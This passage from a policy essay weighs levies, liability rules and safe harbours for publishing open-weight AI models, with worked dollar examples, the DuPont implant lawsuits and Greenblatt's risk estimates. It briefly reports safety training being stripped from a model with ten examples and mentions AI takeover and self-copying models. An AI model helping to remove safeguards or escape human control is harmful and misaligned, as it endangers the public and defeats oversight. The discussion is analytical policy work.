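The $40 million upgrade uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the assumed price. That is above California's threshold but only a fifth of the original compute, so the upgrader does not meet the Commission's test. Under the ARCH Act, the upgrader is liable only if it has also done a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Otherwise the releaser alone could owe damages for abilities that another company spent $40 million adding. That seems harsh, especially since Williams and colleagues think original developers are unlikely to predict the risks of every possible modification.

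Under SB 1047, the releaser would have kept some responsibility in this case too. Before training a model, a developer would have had to consider whether others could use it to create another dangerous covered model. This duty concerned the developer's own precautions and would not have made the developer responsible for everything the new model did.

The rules differ most clearly on distilled models, which are trained to imitate another model. SB 1047 defined a derivative as a copy, and a distilled model contains none of the original's weights. The Commission's test concerns changes to an existing model, so the company that trains the imitation is responsible for it as a new model. The ARCH Act expressly names distillation. A charge on open release should usually leave distilled models out, because people can also imitate a closed model by paying for access to it. Publishing the weights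 adds to the harm only as far as it makes the imitation better, cheaper or harder to stop.

### Why cheap changes stay with the releaser

A compute threshold depends on how much computation a modifier used, but removing safeguards takes very little, so the most dangerous changes can fall far below the threshold. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. California's cost test was $10 million.

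Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot. He is right if the regulator wants to give duties to the people who modify models, because the threshold exempts hobbyists. But a government that charges the releaser mostly wants that exemption, because a low threshold would pass responsibility to an anonymous account with no money. Releasers can also foresee the removal of safeguards, and test for it before publication, more easily than any other modification. Someone who buys $30 million of computing power, by contrast, has money, is known to a cloud provider and can afford to test the result.

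The threshold works badly for companies in between. Victims could find and sue a biotechnology firm that spends $2 million training a model on virology, but under the two compute tests the releaser would still be responsible for the firm's derivative. A better rule would shift responsibility to any modifier that identifies itself and can pay for the harm, however little compute it used.

To apply this rule to a levy, the tax office would have to estimate how much of the expected harm would come from derivatives whose makers can be held to account. If that share is a fifth, the $25 million levy falls to $20 million.

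A compute threshold also gives releasers a way to evade the levy. A releaser could ask a friendly company to run $31 million of pointless training and publish the result under its own name. This would cost more than a $25 million levy but far less than a $250 million one. SB 1047 directed courts to disregard corporate structures that companies had set up to avoid liability, and the ARCH Act treats developers under common management as one. Neither provision would cover two independent companies with a private agreement.

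### Two releasers and a missing modifier

Suppose an untraceable person merges models from companies A and B, removes the safeguards and publishes the result. An attacker, also untraceable, uses it to cause $2 billion in damage. A court finds both companies liable and assigns 30% of the responsibility to A, 20% to B and 50% to the person who made the derivative. The attacker gets no separate share, to keep the arithmetic simple.

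Under joint and several liability, victims can collect the full $2 billion from either company, which can then claim a share from the other. Each company's final payment depends on who bears the missing person's half. If A and B split that half in the three-to-two ratio of their own shares, A pays $1.2 billion in total and B pays $800 million. If A pays first and can recover only B's own 20%, A bears $1.6 billion. Under proportional shares, each company pays only for its own part.

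| Rule | A pays | B pays | Victims' unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, missing half divided | $1.2 billion | $0.8 billion | Nothing |
| Joint and several, A bears the missing half | $1.6 billion | $0.4 billion | Nothing |
| Proportional shares | $0.6 billion | $0.4 billion | $1 billion |

If B has only $100 million, A must pay $1.9 billion under joint and several liability. Under proportional shares, A still pays $600 million, and the victims' unpaid loss grows to $1.3 billion.

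The ARCH Act imposes joint and several liability and divides the cost according to each developer's causal contribution. It does not specify who bears the share of a modifier who falls outside the bill, so either of the first two rows could apply. The Product Liability Directive also allows joint and several liability, but leaves the division to national law.

Proportional shares seem fairer to the releasers, since neither pays for a stranger's crime. But with anonymous derivatives, they would remove much of the reason for holding releasers liable. If a court assigned 90% of the blame to someone who deliberately made a dangerous model, the two companies would pay only $200 million between them. Joint and several liability compensates the victims but falls hardest on the richer company, even if the other was more careless.

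A government could also pay the missing share from a fund. The European Union lets member states compensate victims through special schemes, preferably without public money, when the liable parties are insolvent or nobody can be held liable. A levy on releases could finance such a scheme, at least for losses smaller than this one.

Merging models also creates a problem for the levy. If the attack has a 0.001 chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $2 million a year. Charging both companies the full amount would collect $4 million a year. Charging one $1.2 million and the other $800,000 would collect the right total but could still lead to the wrong releases.

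Suppose each model is harmless alone and worth $1.5 million a year to its releaser, with no benefits to anyone else. Society gains $1.5 million if one company publishes, but only $1 million if both do. Under the divided levy, both companies still publish because each expects to gain more than it pays. A $2 million levy on whichever company published second would prevent the second release. That release adds all the harm here, whereas it added almost none in the earlier example of two equivalent models.

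To set that levy, officials would have to know that the combination was dangerous before anyone had made it. The 37 model families in the RAND review alone form 666 possible pairs, and people also merge three or more models. Officials could test a few likely combinations. For the rest, they would have to divide the estimated harm among the releasers, including harm caused by people nobody can find.

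## What a charge would do to open release

Suppose a company plans to publish a model's weights. The release is worth $20 million to the company, which hopes to attract customers, and $200 million to everyone else who would use or build on the model. Its derivatives carry $50 million of expected harm. All three figures are invented. On balance, the release is worth

$20 million + $200 million − $50 million = $170 million

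A charge equal to the expected harm would stop open release. Because the company gives the weights away, it gains only $20 million from releasing them, and it will not pay a $50 million charge to do so.

Society loses less than $170 million if the company responds to the charge by selling access to the model on its own servers. Suppose the $20 million is how much more the company gains from publishing than from selling access, and that access would bring outsiders $120 million in benefits and carry $5 million of expected harm. Society then loses the company's $20 million and $80 million of outside benefits but avoids $45 million of expected harm, for a net loss of $55 million. The damage from a charge therefore depends heavily on what developers would do instead of publishing.

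### Why negligence law would let this release go ahead

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability makes developers bear all of an activity's costs even though they collect only some of its benefits. Under strict liability, a company that expected to pay in full would face the same $50 million as under the charge, and would not publish. Under negligence law, it would pay only if it had acted unreasonably, and a court that counted the $200 million would find the release justified.

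The court could still expect precautions. If a $5 million safeguard would cut the expected harm from $50 million to $30 million, a careful company would adopt it, publish the model and keep $15 million of its gain.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that supplies its weights to a university, which fine-tunes them carelessly to diagnose rare diseases. A patient then receives a wrong diagnosis. He would hold the university liable, and the developer only if it had some reason to expect carelessness. He adds that people can misuse or modify a general-purpose model in so many ways that its developer can neither foresee them all nor easily insure against them. American courts have used a similar argument to shield companies from liability when their sound components end up in other firms' defective products.

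Hobbyists who strip out a model's safeguards are a harder case, because every releaser of a popular model can foresee that someone will do this. Ramakrishnan leaves open how much developers should owe for foreseeable misuse, but he rejects the view of some in the industry that they should owe nothing.

Negligence law still requires an estimate of a release's benefits, but a court makes it later. The court has more information by then, but it may be ruling after a disaster, and a jury that has heard from the victims may give too little weight to thousands of small benefits elsewhere. Ramakrishnan accepts that legal costs and mistaken verdicts would make developers somewhat too cautious even under negligence, and suggests that judges dismiss weak claims early. Victims also go uncompensated when the developer has taken enough care. In the example, the careful company owes nothing for the remaining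 $30 million of expected harm.

### Subsidies and danger thresholds

An English judge argued in 1880 that if a dangerous machine doesn't earn enough to pay for the damage it does, its owner should stop using it. Ramakrishnan replies that this assumes markets reward everything useful, and points to vaccine makers that probably left the market because of lawsuits.

It would be better to keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits separately, as Shavell and Weil propose. A subsidy of $200 million would make the company's calculation match society's, and anything above $30 million would be enough to get the model published. Weil suggests grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI development that help outsiders most.

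Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could calculate such subsidies even for cars, whose uses it knows well. He also argues that a general subsidy would leave developers with the wrong incentives about which abilities to keep. Suppose a model's knowledge of chemistry gives outsiders $40 million in benefits and adds $10 million in expected harm. Under a charge based on risk, the company would save $10 million by removing that knowledge, and it would receive a fixed subsidy either way. It would remove the knowledge, and society would lose a net $30 million. Only a subsidy that followed the benefits of each ability would prevent this, and he thinks no legislature is likely to create one. This is a strong objection to a levy as well as to strict liability, because both reward a developer for removing any ability that adds to the risk.

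Another reply is to charge only for exceptionally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Courts would struggle to do this on their own. As Ramakrishnan explains, they have generally refused to apply the rule for abnormally dangerous activities to people who merely sell dangerous things, and the rule may not cover activities that have become common. Legislatures can change the rule, but they would still have to decide which abilities are dangerous enough to charge for. A model that can attack a power grid unaided seems to qualify. The answer is less clear for a model that finds flaws in complicated software, or only in simple software.

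Tax laws often contain somewhat arbitrary thresholds, so an imperfect line may be acceptable. The larger problem is that a model above the line can still do more good than harm. A model that finds software flaws, for example, may help defenders more than attackers. Ramakrishnan cites a 2024 statement by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that security experts generally believe this about open-source security tools, but he calls it an open question for AI. A threshold would exempt harmless models from the charge, but not models like the flaw-finding one, whose benefits and risks are both large.

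### What an open model is worth

Replacing the invented $200 million with a real estimate would be hard. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) note that conventional methods can't value a product with no price and an unknown number of copies.

Estimates of the value of ordinary open-source software depend heavily on the method. In a 2024 Harvard Business School working paper, Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated that rewriting the most widely used code once would cost about $4 billion. They estimated that if every company that used the code had to write its own version, the cost would be about $8.8 trillion, roughly 2,000 times as much.

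Neither method suits AI models very well, because most users who lost one model would switch to another. Users' savings are a more natural measure. Suppose 1,000 companies each process ten billion tokens a month, and an open model costs them $1 less per million tokens than the closed model they would otherwise use. Each company saves $120,000 a year, for a total of $120 million. This total overstates the gain to society, because part of it is revenue that closed developers lose. But it also leaves out the value of privacy, research and independence from a single supplier, which could be large.

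If an equally good open model is already available, a new one adds little risk and little benefit. A government that counted only the harm a new model adds but all of its benefits would approve too many releases.

### A game about openness

Qiu and colleagues use game theory to study how regulation affects a developer's choice between open and closed models. In their game, a "generalist" owns a general-purpose model and chooses how open to make it, on a scale from 0 (no release) to 1 (everything public, with no limits on use). A "specialist" then decides how much to spend on fine-tuning it. The two bargain beforehand over how to share the revenue.

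Openness makes fine-tuning cheaper for the specialist, who must also pay more of the cost of running the model. The generalist gives up revenue from selling access but gains some reputation and saves on hosting.

A regulator sets an openness threshold, θ, and a penalty, p, which the generalist pays if its model falls below the threshold. The penalty represents the cost of legal duties that open models are exempt from, such as some of the documentation duties in the EU's AI Act. It therefore encourages developers to make their models more open, while a release charge discourages this.

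The generalist is indifferent between meeting the threshold and keeping its model closed when

p = θ × [(δ − ε − c) × α₁ + α₀]

Here δ is the generalist's share of the revenue from a closed model, ε is the reputation it gains from openness, and c is the cost of hosting. The model's performance, which also determines revenue, is α₀ before fine-tuning and α₁ afterwards. The expression in square brackets is what full openness would cost the generalist.

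Suppose one unit of performance earns $100 million, fine-tuning adds nothing, and δ is 0.5, ε is 0.15 and c is 0.01. A threshold of 0.2 then requires a penalty of at least $26.8 million, and a threshold of 0.5 requires $67 million. If the penalty is lower, the generalist pays it and keeps the model closed, which can leave both players worse off without any gain in openness.

Qiu and colleagues find that for a weak model, the right threshold and penalty can benefit both players, because the specialist's improvements greatly increase the revenue they share. For a strong model, more openness at best moves money from the generalist to the specialist. This fits how companies behave. Google, for example, has published weaker open models while selling access to stronger closed ones.

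If publishing a model is worth $20 million more to a developer than keeping it closed, the developer will publish as long as the release charge is below $20 million. If publishing also exempts the developer from duties that would cost $10 million, it will publish at any charge below $30 million. An exemption for open models can thus offset part of a charge. In the EU, it would offset little of the charge for the most dangerous models, because they keep their systemic-risk duties even when open.

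The game can't show whether a charge is desirable, because it leaves out harm to other people. It also has only one generalist, so no competitor can publish a substitute. And it assumes that preparing a fully open release costs as much as the base model earns, which seems far too high for a company that only has to upload its weights.

### What happened when suppliers feared lawsuits over implants

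In the late 1980s, surgeons noticed that jaw implants made by the American company Vitek were breaking up inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the polymer, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from this use. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every case that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

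Breast implants led to similar lawsuits against silicone suppliers. DuPont, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In a survey of suppliers, about 60% were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others demanded that implant makers promise to cover any damages and prove they had the insurance or assets to do so.

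*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) measured the effect on new implants by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. It left out jaw and breast implants because their own failures could explain a decline. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. American firms cut back more than foreign ones, which had better access to foreign suppliers. The suppliers' patenting of polymers did not fall significantly. The version published in 2022 reports the same pattern.

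DuPont's position resembles a releaser's. It supplied a general-purpose material, another company made something harmful from it, and the victims sought compensation from DuPont because the other company could not pay. Galasso and Luo expect the problem to recur where harm is hard to predict and many of the firms that build on a common input are small enough to go bankrupt, and they name AI as a likely example.

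Their economic model also suggests why a charge would be especially likely to deter the release of free weights. Suppose the keenest buyer will pay at most $1 for a unit of material and the supplier would normally charge 50 cents. If the supplier expects to pay 50 cents in liability on each unit, it raises the price to 75 cents and sells half as much. If it expects to pay more than $1, it leaves the market. A releaser of free weights can't raise a price to cover its liability, so it may withdraw at a much lower level.

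In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making implants. Patenting gradually recovered after four or five years, although Galasso and Luo offer this as an illustration, not a precise estimate of the law's effect. They estimate that the missing implants cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from fewer implant failures.

Other studies show that liability doesn't always discourage innovation. Viscusi and Moore found in 1993 that American firms with higher liability insurance costs tended to spend more on research. Galasso and Luo found that medical-device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability. Their later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), found that lawsuits against the device makers themselves had mixed effects. Both the firms that were sued and others making the same kind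 of device introduced fewer new products, but patenting did not slow and the lawsuits appear to have led to safer devices.

The implant case is therefore evidence of what can happen when a supplier earns little from a risky use and cannot predict what it will owe. Amazon and Nvidia, which earn most of their money elsewhere, may be in that position with open weights. A company whose whole business depends on open models would have more reason to keep releasing them.

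The DuPont case also differs from AI in important ways. When DuPont stopped selling, implant makers ran out of material, whereas developers can keep using every model already published. A releaser also decides what its model can do, while DuPont sold a standard polymer and had little influence over how jaw implants were designed. Most importantly, the suppliers feared an unknown number of lawsuits. A $25 million levy is expensive, but the releaser knows the amount before publishing. If the levy came with protection from lawsuits for careful releasers, it might discourage fewer releases than strict liability with the same expected cost.

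### Who would stop publishing

An upfront charge would discourage different releasers than liability after harm occurs. The table gives rough judgements of who would be discouraged from releasing a dangerous model under either a $25 million levy or strict liability without compulsory insurance.

| Releaser | What it gains by publishing | Response to the levy | Response to strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
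| University | Reputation and further research | Stops unless someone else pays | Depends on how cautious its lawyers are |
| Non-profit | Progress towards its aims | Stops unless a donor pays | May continue, because it has little to lose |
| Small firm | Customers for its paid services | Keeps the model closed and sells access | May continue, and go bankrupt after a disaster |
| Large company | Sales of chips, cloud services or other products | Pays if those sales are worth more | May withdraw, as DuPont did |

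A levy would leave open release mainly to companies that profit from other products their free models help sell. If a chip maker earns an extra $60 million in profit on chips because it releases free models, it can pay a $25 million levy and still come out ahead. A university whose model benefits the public just as much would have no such profit to pay the levy from. Strict liability, by contrast, has the least effect on releasers who are too poor to pay damages.

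If the levy applied only above a danger threshold, most universities and small firms would never owe it, because few can afford to train a model that would cross the threshold. The threshold, and the cost of proving that a model falls below it, therefore matter more to them than the levy's rate.

American product liability law already treats commercial releasers differently from noncommercial ones. Ramakrishnan thinks it would almost certainly not apply to a developer that publishes weights without a commercial motive, though ordinary negligence law would. Product liability law might apply to a company that gives away a model to increase sales of another product. That distinction makes sense for deciding who can afford to pay, but a charity's model is as useful to an attacker as a company's.

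### Whether releases would move abroad

A country that charges its own developers may get the same models from somewhere else. The release discussed earlier had $50 million of expected harm and $200 million of outside benefits, both spread evenly over five years. If an untaxed foreign laboratory publishes an equally good model four months after the planned date, the charge prevents only about $3.3 million of harm, as in the earlier example of two companies. It also delays $13.3 million of benefits, and the domestic company loses its $20 million.

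China is the obvious source of such releases, and American businesses already use its open models. The open model that Hugging Face used against OpenAI's agents was also Chinese, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). Ramakrishnan reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in April 2026 that Chinese open models would match his company's most capable hacking model within a year and a half.

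This is good evidence that users would have an alternative, but weaker evidence that American developers would move abroad. A company with staff, customers and data centres in the United States can't escape a levy by uploading a file from another country, and keeping its next model closed would be much easier than moving. The most likely result is that domestic developers publish less and foreign developers gain their users.

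American policy could reduce that effect. AsiaOne reports that in July 2026 the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese makers of open models over alleged theft of American technology. ASCII's *NVIDIAジェンスン・ファンCEO、X初投稿で「オープンウェイトAI」支持を表明 25社・団体の共同書簡を公開* (2026) links the discussion of tighter rules to the rapid rise of the Chinese models Kimi and Qwen.

Sanctions would work mainly on businesses that obey the law. If the United States taxed its own open models and kept Chinese ones out, American companies would have fewer open models, while an attacker could still download the Chinese weights. An international agreement to charge every releaser would avoid this, but countries that benefit from publishing free models would have little reason to join.

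### The argument over open weights in 2026

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter defending open weights, signed by 25 companies and groups, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. OpenAI later signed, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*.

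The letter appeared days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents. AsiaOne reports that American lawmakers had responded with a bill requiring a "kill switch" in AI models. Since releasers can't switch off published copies, a strict requirement could amount to a ban on open release.

According to *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (Ergocun, 2026), the companies argue that open models strengthen competition and let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training it themselves. They say businesses can also keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. On safety, they argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while many researchers can examine an open model and find its weaknesses. They ask lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions" that would push innovation overseas, and to deal with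 stolen technology through targeted legal measures.

They also concede the main premise of the case for a charge. NTV's Turkish summary, *Yapay zekada açık kaynak savaşı. Dev teknoloji şirketlerinden ortak bildiri* (2026), reports that they acknowledge that published weights leave the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to track. They conclude that prohibition is the wrong response. That doesn't rule out a charge, which lets a release go ahead if it is valuable enough to the releaser. But a charge high enough to stop most releases would have much the same effect as prohibition.

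Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Hugging Face hosts them, and Meta and Mistral publish them. Closed developers have the opposite interest. These interests don't show who is right, but they are reasons to be wary of any company's figures for the benefits or the danger. Supporters of restrictions can cite Clark's prediction as a warning about what will soon be public, and opponents can reply that American restrictions would not keep it from becoming public.

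### Expected deaths against later risks

A year before the letter, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) tried to quantify the harms and benefits of open release in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* He estimated that releasing open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which only well-guarded closed models had this ability.

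Most of those expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large pandemic. Greenblatt's example is COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks the releases would raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total requires either an increase about three times as large or some allowance for worse pandemics. He calls the estimate very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many moderately competent terrorists there are.

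He values the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open release are that large. To match the damage, they would have to add about 0.1% to 1% to GDP.

Greenblatt nevertheless concludes that such releases would probably do more good than harm, because he is more worried about later AI systems that people can't control. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%. Open weights let researchers outside the large companies study and modify capable models, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. If this reduces the risk of a takeover even slightly, it could save more lives than would be lost because of the releases. He doesn't campaign for the releases, since the deaths would be a grave harm and the benefit is uncertain. He would probably oppose open weights for models that can greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves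 and survive without human help.

The argument is weakest on the size of the research benefit. One commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If that is typical, developers could publish the small models and keep the dangerous ones closed without much harm to research. Greenblatt replied that researchers did use fairly large models and would probably use larger ones in future, but he agreed that the benefit was uncertain. He also accepts that it would shrink if AI companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

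His figures would make any levy based on expected harm impossible to pay, so the levy would in practice be a ban. Even his low estimate, $100 billion a year, is 10,000 times the $10 million a year used to calculate the $25 million levy, and it would come to $500 billion over five years. The levy would also ignore the benefit he considers decisive, a small reduction in the chance of an AI takeover, because no tax office could credibly subtract it. Someone who rejects his views about takeover but accepts his estimate of deaths should want these models kept closed, which a government could require without a levy.

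### Ways to discourage fewer releases

A government could soften a charge by capping it, exempting some releasers or models, rewarding staged release, or offering a safe harbour to developers that take specified precautions. The table shows each option applied to the $170 million example, on the assumption that staged release cuts the expected harm from $50 million to $30 million and that the safe harbour requires a $5 million safeguard that cuts it by the same amount.

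| Measure | Cost to the company | Does it publish? | Expected harm left unpriced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full charge | $50 million | No | None |
| Cap of $15 million | $15 million | Yes | $35 million |
| Exemption below a danger threshold, with this model above it | $50 million | No | None from this model, but all the harm from exempt ones |
| Exemption for non-profits, if the releaser is one | Nothing | Yes | $50 million |
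| Staged release | $30 million | No | None |
| Safe harbour | $5 million | Yes | $30 million |

A cap on the charge would allow many releases that the full charge would prevent, including some that should not happen. The developer of a model with $500 million of expected harm would also pay $15 million, which would leave $485 million uncharged and give the developer little reason to make the model safer.

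Exempting models below a danger threshold would discourage far fewer harmless releases than charging for every model, and it would leave little expected harm uncharged. If 1,000 exempt models each carried $10,000 of expected harm, the uncharged total would be only $10 million. Exempting non-profits is harder to defend, because the danger depends on the model and not on who publishes it. A company could also pay a non-profit to publish its model.

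Staged release reduces the harm itself. A developer might first offer a model on its own servers, then give the weights to operators of power grids and hospitals so they can repair their systems, and publish the weights later. OpenAI did something similar in 2019, when it published the smallest version of GPT-2 and held back the larger ones. Ramakrishnan describes related arrangements that give trusted researchers full access while the public uses the model only through the developer's servers. These would preserve some of the research value that matters to Greenblatt.

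However, a six-month delay could cost outsiders up to $20 million if the benefits are spread evenly over five years, though hosted access would reduce that loss. Staging also helps less against harms that defenders can't fix in six months, such as synthetic abuse imagery. In the example, staging alone isn't enough for the release to go ahead, because it lowers the charge only to $30 million.

A safe harbour gives roughly the result that Ramakrishnan wants from negligence law, but the developer knows in advance what it has to do. For biological risks, the conditions could include removing virology material from the training data. Greenblatt guesses that this could cut the risk by a factor of two or three, although terrorists could train a model on the material again. He also wants companies that release open-weight models to support better screening of synthetic DNA orders, which he thinks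 could remove most of the risk as long as AI helps only with known weapons. But a safe harbour gives developers no reason to go beyond its conditions, and officials would have to update them whenever someone found a new way to defeat a safeguard.

Charging a fraction of the expected harm would be better than a cap. At a rate of 20%, the company in the example would pay $10 million and publish. A company whose model carried $500 million of expected harm would pay $100 million, and would save $50 million by halving that harm. A cap of $10 million would charge both companies the same. A 20% rate would still leave 80% of the expected harm uncharged, so officials would still need the power to refuse the worst releases.
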